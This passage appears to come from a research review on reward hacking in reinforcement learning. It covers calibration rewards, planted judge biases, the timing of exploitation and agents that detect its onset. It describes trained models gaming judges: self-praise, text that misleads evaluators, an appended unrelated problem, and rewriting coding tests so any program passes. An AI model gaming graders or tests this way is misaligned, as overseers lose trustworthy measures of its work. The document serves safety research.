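Caveats can rise while hedges fall because the judges reward different text. The OpenAssistant reward model learned from people who slightly preferred answers without hedges. The medical rubrics contain criteria that a caveat satisfies, and they put half their weight on stating specific facts, where hedging earns nothing extra. A policy trained on such rubrics could write "It's 400 mg. Always consult a doctor" and, if asked how confident it is, answer "10 out of 10". None of these experiments measured all three features in one policy, so how often they occur together is unknown.

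### Confidence over the course of training

The results so far on hedges, stated confidence and disclaimers all come from comparing models before and after training. Most of the evidence on step-by-step changes during training comes from math, where a program checks the final answer and no judge evaluates the tone.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for about 120 steps, and the model's average confidence rose steadily from 0.88 to above 0.98. This figure appears to be based on the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, not on a number it stated. A judge can't see token probabilities, so their rise is a by-product of making rewarded answers more probable.

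Stated confidence behaved differently in the same experiment. Its calibration error, averaged over five math benchmarks, fell from 0.435 to 0.372 because accuracy rose from 46% to 57%. But AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so by the end stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found a more extreme case with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After ordinary training on correctness, the model got 37% of answers wrong, its calibration error was 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. These figures match a model that always reports complete certainty, as in the PPO run that asked for confidence. Calibration error had fallen from 0.53 before training, even though the model's stated confidence had become useless for telling right answers from wrong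 ones. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

The reward in that experiment never depended on a stated number, so a policy can become fully confident without any bias in the judge. Answers can also grow longer without judge bias. This makes before-and-after comparisons of released models hard to interpret.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used token probabilities to compare five base models with their instruction-tuned counterparts. On 22,267 factual questions, each base model gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95, and the tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many. Part of the increase came from the chat format. When three of the tuned models received the same bare prompts as the base models, the ratio fell to between 4 and 14. In one model family with a public checkpoint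 after each training stage, supervised fine-tuning narrowed the model's choice of first word, and preference training then widened the lead of the top choice. These checkpoints show the stage at which each change occurred, but not the training step.

### Rewards that score calibration

Developers can also make calibration part of the reward. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer and used

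$$R \;=\; z \;-\; (q - z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 1 costs 0.30 on average and stating 0.7 costs 0.21, the lowest possible cost. The expected reward is then 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49. In general, an honest policy earns p² for an answer with probability p of being right, so it always gains by finding a better answer.

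Some other scoring rules fail this test. If the squared penalty is replaced with a logarithmic one, an answer with an even chance of being right scores at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The policy would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which scores 0.

The Brier reward reduced calibration error on the training task to 0.03, while accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under ordinary training. On the other six datasets, calibration error fell to 0.21. The correctness and calibration parts of the reward both rose smoothly during training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) similarly reports that calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy stayed about the same. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) extends the method to agents, scoring the confidence stated at each step against the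 outcome of the whole attempt.

However, calibration error can fall without stated confidence getting any better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, followed Qwen3-8B through training with the same Brier reward. Calibration error fell, but AUROC, which measures this separation, did not rise. The model kept using a few high numbers and only changed how often it used each one. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard math benchmark than on an easier one, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

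They trace this to how the model stated its confidence before training. In three models they sampled, fewer than 5% of answers came with a confidence below 0.5, and they prove that the push on each possible number is proportional to how often the policy already states it. The toy model starts slowly for the same reason. Suppose 0.5 is the right confidence for a set of hard questions, but a policy states 0.95 on 98% of its answers and 0.5 on the other 2%. The push toward 0.5 is then about a thirteenth of what it would be if the policy used the two numbers equally often.

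Their remedy is supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale. The target confidence for each answer is the average of its correctness (1 or 0) and the model's success rate on the question. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. This improved both calibration and AUROC with each of five reinforcement learning methods.

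It isn't clear how general the problem is. Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward on the same collection of math problems, and the model's AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.75. They had turned off its long reasoning, which may account for the difference. Accuracy was lower, though, averaging 56.5% compared with 57.4% for ordinary GRPO when both stated a confidence, and it fell from 40.0% to 32.8% on one small benchmark. Their own method rewards the tokens that state the confidence separately from the tokens that solve the problem. It reached about 61% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.13.

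The optimizer can also make models overconfident even when the reward is well designed. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random events. Calibration error was under 0.01 with PPO, and also with GRPO when its division by the standard deviation was removed. With standard GRPO the error was 0.24, and the models gave the highest available probability to any event more likely than not and the lowest to the rest.

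For example, suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and a group contains two predictions, 0.65 and 0.75. Under a squared penalty, the higher one scores better by 0.06 when the event happens, and the lower one scores better by 0.14 when it doesn't. Averaged over many events, the two effects cancel (0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14), so the policy stays near 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two margins equal. Because the higher prediction scores better 70% of the time, the policy's predictions then keep rising. The effects fail to cancel in this simple way only when all the predictions in a group share one outcome. In question answering, each answer is right or wrong separately, and Damani and colleagues reached their error of 0.03 with a modified GRPO.

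### Learning not to say "I don't know"

A policy can also express doubt by declining to answer. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else discourages this, because even a wild guess has some chance of earning 1, while "I don't know" never does.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with PPO on competition math and then gave them questions with no answer, such as problems missing a key number. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. After training, the four models gave that reply to 0% to 8% of unanswerable word problems, and refusal rates had fallen by more than 80% in some cases.

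The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. After training, three of the four models declined 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems. They also declined 70% to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although they had trained only on math. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by 0 to 5 points, and by up to 10 on one set of 40 competition problems. The fourth and smallest model declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. If it almost never wrote "I don't know" before training, the reward would have had little to reinforce. These are also before-and-after figures.

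Rewarding caution can also teach models a shortcut. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models trained to avoid false claims in long answers learned to include less information, so the training needed countermeasures to keep the answers useful. Training models to decline unanswerable questions, however, was straightforward and did not harm their other abilities.

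## Planted judge biases and the timing of their exploitation

In most of the runs described so far, researchers could only estimate the judge's bonus for a feature, and few measured enough checkpoints to say when exploitation began. Some have since planted the bonus themselves, so they know its size and can compute every answer's score with and without it, but they still need frequent measurements to tell when exploitation begins. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, taught a Llama model about 52 reward-model biases and then used DPO to make it exploit them, but they measured exploitation only once per training stage.

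### A clean judge with a known bonus

Wang and colleagues planted one bias at a time in a setup they call CHERRL and recorded every training step. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, either on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable constraints, or on the medical conversations in HealthBench. One Qwen3.5-27B judge graded each answer against a rubric, which gave a clean score between 0 and 1. A second judge, running the same model, looked only for the planted feature. The reward was

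$$J_{\text{biased}} \;=\; J_{\text{clean}} \;+\; 0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature was therefore worth as much as half the rubric, which is probably far more than most accidental biases are worth. The clean score also comes from an AI judge, so it can have biases of its own. When two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps themselves, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

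The four planted biases favored particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise, and answers in three parts. The favored wording was "empower" and related words on VerInstruct, and a "feel free" closing on HealthBench. Self-praising answers ended with a note about how well they met the request.

Onset requires two conditions to hold at the same time. The average gap between the biased and clean scores must be at least 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, depending on the setting. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of all answers earned the bonus. The feature must also appear in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of high-scoring answers, those with a total score of at least 0.99. An answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify, so the gap is probably the harder condition to meet. Wang and colleagues report the most common onset step across the 12 combinations of thresholds.

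| Dataset | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
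| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 43.2 |

*The benchmark is IFBench for VerInstruct and HealthBench for HealthBench. Training without a bonus gave 33.3 and 47.4.*

In these six runs, the biased score kept rising after onset while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two runs, one rewarding warm closings on VerInstruct and the other rewarding the three-part format on HealthBench, the feature never increased sharply.

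Self-praise took off last on both datasets but did the most damage, leaving both models well below their scores before training (31.7 and 42.8). An outside benchmark with an AI judge might not have revealed this damage. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising model from VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5.

### Does task success explain the timing?

Wang and colleagues argue that a policy discovers a feature sooner when the feature tends to appear in answers that also do the task well. They measured this tendency with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any run had reached onset, and counted a task as solved if the clean score was above 0.5. Suppose 1,000 early answers divide as follows:

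| | Task solved | Task not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Answer praises itself | 20 | 54 |
| Answer doesn't | 380 | 546 |

Among solved tasks, the odds of self-praise are 20/380, or 0.053. Among unsolved ones, they are 54/546, or 0.099. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.53, which is the value for self-praise on VerInstruct. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups. When the ratio is below 1, rewarding good answers tends to discourage the feature, which works against the bonus.

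In the six runs, features with lower odds ratios generally took off later. This order holds without exception within each dataset. When the two datasets are combined, the only exception is the favored words on VerInstruct, which had the highest ratio but took off third. If the odds ratio were unrelated to onset, six runs would fit the pattern at least this well about 3% of the time. However, the pattern depends heavily on self-praise, since the other four ratios all lie between 0.86 and 1.09.

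Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the settings with different bonuses, and those runs mostly contradict the claim.

| Bonus | Format on VerInstruct: onset | Odds ratio | Words on HealthBench: onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 133 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 91 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 70 | 0.87 |

With a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, the format had a higher odds ratio than the favored words but took off much later. When the ratio covers only the first 30 steps, this is true for all three bonuses, with ratios between 0.93 and 1.07 for the format and between 0.77 and 0.81 for the favored words. The paper nevertheless says a low ratio is linked to a late onset at every bonus.

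Pooling answers from 60 steps may also create some of the link between early onset and a high odds ratio. Task success tends to rise during training, so a feature that has begun to spread by step 60 will appear more often in the later, better answers, which raises its odds ratio. Early onset would then cause the high ratio rather than result from it. With a bonus of 0.5, the odds ratio for the favored health words was 0.78 over 30 steps and 0.91 over 60.

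The odds ratios also seem too close to 1 to account for such long delays. A ratio of 0.53 means a gap of at most 16 percentage points in how often answers with and without the feature solve the task, whatever the underlying rates. If a solved task scored 1 and an unsolved one 0, self-praise would lower the average reward by at most 0.16 and add 0.5, for a net gain of at least 0.34. In the toy model, onset would then take at most about 1.5 times as long as for a feature unrelated to success, but self-praise on VerInstruct took four times as long as the favored words.

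Rarity is a more likely explanation for much of the delay. A model that answers health questions may well invite further questions from the start, but it is unlikely to praise its own answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two features that never took off were too rare in their settings. But they don't report how common any feature was before training, so the effect of rarity can't be separated from that of the odds ratio.

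### Speed after onset and the size of the bonus

Once exploitation began, the favored words, warm closings and self-praise all spread quickly. With a bonus of 0.5, the prevalence of favored words in health answers rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The three-part format on VerInstruct, however, took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

The researchers tested whether the three-part format was harder to write than the other features by asking the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature 300 times. It produced the favored words in every response, a warm closing in 98.7%, self-praise in 95%, and the three-part format in 66%. They conclude that difficulty limits how fast a policy can exploit a bias.

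That can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that attempts the format and succeeds two times in three still gets two-thirds of the bonus on average, yet the favored health words grew about 26 times as fast as the format in log-odds. The format may also conflict with the constraints in VerInstruct's prompts, as markdown conflicts with what many questions ask for. The format on VerInstruct is the only feature that spread slowly, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

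Changing the bonus affected the two features differently. Onset for the favored health words came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0. The toy model would predict a larger difference under plain policy gradient, but GRPO's rescaling reduces the effect of bonus size. The climb from 20% to 60% took 29 steps with the smallest bonus, 18 with the middle one and 20 with the largest.

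The size of the bonus hardly affected how quickly the format spread. Prevalence reached 20% at step 171, 171 or 169, depending on the bonus, and 30% at step 311, 311 or 312. The reported onset still moved from step 316 to step 262, possibly because of how the onset rule works. A gap of 0.12 requires 40% of answers to earn a bonus of 0.3, but only 12% to earn a bonus of 1.0. Wang and colleagues don't mention adjusting the thresholds.

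If more than tripling the bonus did not change the format's growth, the bonus may not have caused that growth. The clean judge may have favored three-part answers too, or the format may have helped with the task. The run without a bonus could settle this, but Wang and colleagues report only its benchmark scores, not how many of its answers had three parts.

### How much the starting frequency matters

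Two other studies measured how common a feature was before training. In the post *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that sells model training, asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest. Each training run secretly rewarded one word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
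| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when its run ended at step 100. The researchers conclude that no feature is too rare for a policy to learn, though they tested only features that the model had written at least once.

For words with starting frequencies above 1%, the timings fit the logistic version of the toy model: "forgotten" and "midnight" both gained log-odds at about 0.23 per step. The three rarest words took much longer than that rate implies, but their starting frequencies are very uncertain. All six frequencies are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" may have appeared in only one, two and three stories, respectively. If so, chance could easily have produced the order of their timings.

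In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) planted features in the policy instead of the judge. Their judges checked math answers against a reference solution and sometimes accepted an answer with no content, such as a lone brace or the words "Thought process:". For each judge, the researchers measured the false-positive rate of 14 such patterns, meaning how often the judge accepted each one on 471 problems.

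Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote one of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them. They rotated these percentages among the patterns, so a pattern could be common in one run and rare in another with the same judge.

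From these measurements they calculated each pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded responses it should earn per training step at the start. With 256 responses per step,

$$\text{exposure} \;=\; 256 \times \text{starting frequency} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

In one run, the policy claimed authority for its answer ("with my advanced algorithms") in 2.13% of responses, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The policy claimed to have a proof without giving one in 0.59% of responses, and the judge accepted this 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, although the judge accepted the unsupported claim of proof more often.

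In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues ran GRPO 36 times across seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points, as a share of all test answers, at two evaluations in a row. The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In six of those runs, the first pattern was also the one that fooled the judge most often, and in only two was it the one that the policy wrote most often.

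Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. The fitted relation puts onset at about step 140 for an exposure of 2 and about step 70 for an exposure of 4. Doubling the exposure therefore roughly halves the time to onset, as the toy model predicts for a rare feature under plain policy gradient. The patterns exploited first had each received between 234 and 804 rewards by the time exploitation began.

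The predictions are more useful for ranking patterns than for predicting when onset occurs. In ten later runs, the researchers recorded a forecast before training. Exposure predicted the right pattern in nine of them, and onset in those nine fell within the forecast's 90% range, but the ranges were wide. For the run in the example above, the forecast was step 82, with a range from 44 to 153, and onset came at step 60. In all six later runs with only two planted patterns, onset came earlier than forecast, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

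In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern to take off had replaced the first by step 300. It took off 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first, and in all three runs it fooled the judge more often. GRPO compares answers within a group, so once an exploit that works 69% of the time fills most groups, one that works 86% of the time scores above average. In the toy model, a common feature crowds out a rarer one with the same reward, but here the rarer one had a higher reward and was still common enough for the policy to keep sampling it.

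In CHERRL, the second judge should give the bonus almost every time the feature appears, so exposure depends almost entirely on the feature's starting frequency. If the account by Lyu and colleagues also applies here, features that were more common at the start should have begun their rapid growth earlier, and counting how often each feature appeared in the starting model's answers would have predicted the order.

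Exposure was a successful predictor when Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within the same run, where the prompts, learning rate and policy are identical. Deng and colleagues compared separate coding runs, in which these differed, and found that more cheating at the start didn't always bring an earlier onset. These results don't conflict, because a starting rate can help predict which feature a policy will exploit first without predicting how soon that will happen under new settings.

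Prediction error seems to depend on the recipe's settings. One of the eight test recipes had a learning rate less than half that of the other seven, and both the simulator and the estimate from five real runs predicted its onset with no error. This is probably because most of its runs never reached onset, and Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset for such runs. Without this recipe, their typical errors rise slightly, to 13% for the simulator and 27% for the five-run estimate.

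The choice of model may matter as much as the training method. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes many attempts to use reinforcement learning to make 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models exploit flawed coding tests. The models learned to do so very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on examples of exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used unfamiliar ones in about 25% of cases without being asked, compared with under 5% for Qwen 3 32B. CHERRL's onset steps all come from a single Qwen 3 model, so they may be a poor guide to other model families.

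### Easy tasks, hard tasks and onset

Task difficulty changes how strongly a bonus influences the model. In a second set of experiments, Prime Intellect gave the model one writing prompt with nine requirements and secretly rewarded the word "silver". Only the scoring of the requirements changed between runs.

| Scoring of the requirements | Task score during training | Steps until half the answers used "silver" |
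|---|---|---|
| Must meet all nine | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest one counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must meet any one | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all nine | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the task score couldn't improve, either because the task was impossible or the model had already mastered it. The bonus then accounted for almost all the difference between the answers' scores, as in the earlier example of a slight preference for bullets. These again appear to be single runs, so the order of the middle three could be chance.

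Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard prompts. They trained 12 pairs of runs with the same judge and starting policy, one on hard prompts and the other on easy ones. In seven pairs, only the policy trained on hard prompts exploited a pattern, and in the other five, neither did. The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Easy tasks sped up exploitation in the "silver" runs but prevented it here, probably because the word "silver" can go into an answer that also meets the requirements, while an empty math answer replaces a real one. On easy prompts, the judges that were prone to errors accepted 61% to 67% of all responses early in training. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time then does worse than an honest attempt, so GRPO discourages it. On hard prompts, where these judges accepted only about 20% of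 responses, the same pattern does far better than average.

Most judge-favored features, such as caveats and bulleted summaries, resemble the secret word because a policy can add them to an answer that already completes the task. This suggests that easy prompts offer little protection against them.

Deng and colleagues studied cheating that replaces real work, in coding tasks where the model could write its own, weaker tests. Putting easy problems first made cheating take over earlier than many other orderings did. They suggest this happens because hard problems then bunch up late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the cheating ones. They also used their simulator to choose four new orderings of the same problems. Without any change to the reward, cheating took over 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orderings. The share of honest, correct solutions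 before that point was also slightly higher.

### Finding the onset in training logs

A developer who didn't plant the bias has no clean score to compare with the reward. Wang and colleagues tested whether AI agents could still find when the exploitation began, using only logs of each step's prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. Their agent, based on Qwen3.5-plus, could sample answers from any step, run Python on them and keep notes on its hypotheses. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simple monitor that looked at three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

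| Detector | Total error over six runs (steps) | Total distance outside the reference ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Specialized agent, larger Qwen3.5 model | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
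| Simple monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |
| Simple monitor that also sees scores | 300 | 255 | 3 |

*The errors for the simple monitors cover only the three runs they detected.*

The best agent placed the onset within 16 steps of the reference in five runs. In the format run it was 82 steps late, but still inside that run's wide range. It succeeded by comparing checkpoints. A closing line such as "feel free to ask" looks harmless in any single answer and becomes suspicious only when it goes from rare at step 50 to nearly universal at step 150. The simple monitor judged each answer separately and missed all three HealthBench runs. In a development run with a different model, an agent that looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

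Agents were better at identifying when a change happened than what caused it. On the HealthBench run where the judge favored certain words, one version of the specialized agent wrongly attributed the change to longer answers and the second to self-praise, although both cited the "feel free" closings as evidence. On the HealthBench self-praise run, the second version's estimate of the timing was off by one step, but it wrongly attributed the change to a formatting template.

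Some onset estimates that appear wrong may be right. Claude Code with Haiku put the onset of exploitation in that run at step 158, about 300 steps early, because answers were getting longer. If the clean judge favored long answers, as rubric judges often do, the policy may well have been exploiting that bias before the planted one.

All six test runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agents would raise a false alarm. The two runs in which the feature never became common would have been a natural test of this. The agents also worked with the complete log after training had ended. Dating a change is much easier when the later answers are available, and nobody has shown that the same method would detect exploitation in time to stop a run.

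Simple statistics take less compute, but they give little warning. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reports that in image generation, none of the average reward, its variance or the KL divergence reliably showed when exploitation began. Human experts put the onset at step 200 in one test. The KL divergence spiked, but all the rewards changed abruptly at the same time, so the spike didn't show which one was responsible.

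Prime Intellect found that the variance of the secret word's reward peaked within two steps of takeoff in every run where the word spread. This follows mathematically because the variance of a yes/no reward is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers with the feature, and this is largest when p is one half. The peak therefore marks the midpoint of the rise, when the feature is already easy to see. Computing the variance also requires knowing which feature to look for.

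A developer who already suspects a particular exploit may be able to estimate its probability before it appears in ordinary samples. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a method that fine-tunes a copy of the model on exploits, gives the original model the start of the copy's reasoning, and corrects the estimate for how unlikely the original was to write that opening. Early in training, when a warning would help most, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

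## Training runs that changed suddenly

In the planted-bias runs, most features spread within a few dozen steps of onset, although the bonus never changed. Runs without a planted bias can change just as abruptly, but this is harder to explain because nobody knows beforehand which feature to count. Two projects show how the growth curve depends on the judge and on the formula that turns its verdicts into a reward.

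### Three judges, one reward

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 math model with GRPO against judges that never saw the correct answers. They made three judges from the same 14-billion-parameter model. An outcome judge gave only a yes or no on the whole solution. A step judge marked each step correct or incorrect before giving its yes or no, and an explaining judge also wrote a reason for each mark. In the basic setup, the reward was 1 for a final yes and 0 for a final no, whichever judge was used.

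With the step judge and the explaining judge, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. With the outcome judge, training went smoothly until about step 400, when the policies' accuracy on competition math suddenly fell to nearly zero. They had learned to follow a failed attempt with an unrelated problem that they could solve, and the judge graded that one instead. In one example, the policy answered 2.5 to a question about a morning walk, where the right answer was 204. It then multiplied a two-number matrix by −½ and received full marks.

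The judges that checked more failed first, which is odd. All three runs started from the same policy, so the trick was equally rare at first, and the difference in timing must come from the judge or from chance. Lyu and colleagues found that time to onset roughly doubles when a judge wrongly accepts a pattern half as often. If that holds here, the outcome judge accepted the extra problems a quarter to an eighth as often as the other two. Giving all three judges the same doctored solutions would test this without any training. These appear to be single runs, so chance could account for some of the gap.

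A rule stopped the trick by rewarding only solutions that contained exactly one answer with no text after it. With this rule, the explaining judge produced the best policy of the three, which averaged 47.4% on six math benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on the true answers. So how quickly a policy exploits a judge under one reward is a poor predictor of how useful the judge will be under another.

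A plot of the reward doesn't always show a collapse in accuracy. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded the policy for being certain of its own answers, the reward rose steadily throughout training, but accuracy collapsed after 150 steps as the policy became confidently wrong.

### Paying for correct steps

The same project also produced slow growth. In another version of the reward, the judge's marks on individual steps counted directly:

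$$R \;=\; 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} \;+\; 0.6\,y$$

Here n is the number of steps in the solution, k is the number marked correct, and y is 1 if the final verdict is yes and 0 otherwise. The average number of steps and the reward both rose steadily. The policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. The later solution used nine steps for material that the earlier one had covered in two. Both solutions reached the right answer.

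The formula suggests why this growth was gradual. Adding trivial steps lowers the share of steps that the judge marks wrong. If two steps are marked wrong, lengthening a solution from 19 steps to 39 raises the correct share from 89% to 95% and the reward by about 0.02. Each added step raises the reward slightly less than the one before, so the reward doesn't jump at any particular length. A gain of 0.02 is small, but GRPO enlarges it when all the solutions in a group get the same verdict.

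A different formula had the opposite effect. It gave each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps in the solution, and GRPO then subtracted the average over all the steps in the group. Suppose that average is 0.1. Each step of a correct ten-step solution earns 0.1 and has an advantage of 0, while a correct one-step solution earns 1 and has an advantage of 0.9. The policy learned to put whole solutions into one step, even though this part of the reward had only a fifth of the total weight. The explaining judge had graded both runs, so the direction of growth was due to the arithmetic rather than the judge preferring long or short solutions.

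In a third scheme, training reinforced only the steps marked correct in good solutions and discouraged only the steps marked wrong in bad ones. The number of steps then grew without leveling off. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which missed more errors as solutions got longer and so left fewer steps to discourage. If they are right, increases in length made training less likely to discourage further increases.

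### Late changes in 1,200-step runs

Most of the runs described so far lasted a few hundred steps. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran training for up to 1,200 steps. They followed the design Gao and colleagues used in 2022. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges and had the large model score the checkpoints on 1,000 separate prompts.

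The small judges that gave a score without reasoning first ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and training against every one of them ended in decoupling. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the large evaluator rose and then fell. With a larger judge, the fall generally came later and from a higher peak, which agrees with the 2022 results.

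A KL penalty did not prevent the fall. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried four strengths between 0.001 and 0.1, though only with the 14-billion-parameter judge and one policy. Even the strongest penalty is weak in the toy model. With β = 0.1, if one answer scored one standard deviation better than another, training would eventually multiply its odds relative to the other by about 22,000.

The other judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the large evaluator's score rose instead of falling, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. The researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies and found that it had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text that misled automatic evaluators into giving high marks. On a plot, the late rise in score looks like a breakthrough in quality.

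So the reference measure had failed along with the training judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues revised the large evaluator's instructions several times to warn it about such answers, but this did not work. The answers also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing questions in Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies scored much lower on that benchmark, so the outcome also depends on the starting model.

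How well a judge agreed with the large evaluator on ordinary answers did not predict which way a run would go.

| Judge | Agreement with the large evaluator | Large evaluator's score during training |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| No reasoning, 14B, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, not shown the evaluator's reasoning | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
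| Reasoning, 8B, not shown the evaluator's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, trained on the evaluator's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose slowly, then fast |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained on the evaluator's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose slowly, then fast |

*Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 would be perfect agreement.*

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but their runs ended very differently. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that access to the evaluator's reasoning is essential to an effective judge. A less flattering interpretation fits the answers better. A judge that learns to reason like the evaluator may also learn its blind spots, so that the same answers mislead both. The imitation would have to be fairly close, because the evaluator's score still fell with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, though less severely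 than with a non-reasoning judge of that size.

### An exploit that retreated before it spread

Growth can also reverse. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on coding problems and let them edit the tests that graded their programs. In roughly the first ten steps, the models rewrote the tests in many of their answers, but most of these attempts failed because their programs couldn't pass even the rewritten tests. The models then went back to honest attempts until about step 25, when they started rewriting the tests again, this time so that any program would pass. This soon became the dominant behavior. The pattern appeared in all five repeats with each model.

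The shape of a plot of cheating depends on whether the classifier counts every edit to the tests or only the edits that work. Successful cheating would stay near zero for 25 steps and then jump, while attempts would start high, dip and rise again.

Wu and Tang attribute the return of cheating to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, one model kept finding honest solutions and never went back to cheating, but the other found fewer and went back. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update. Lower limits made cheating return sooner in both models. This is good evidence that a strategy can become advantageous because the alternatives earn too little reward, even when the strategy and the tests stay the same.

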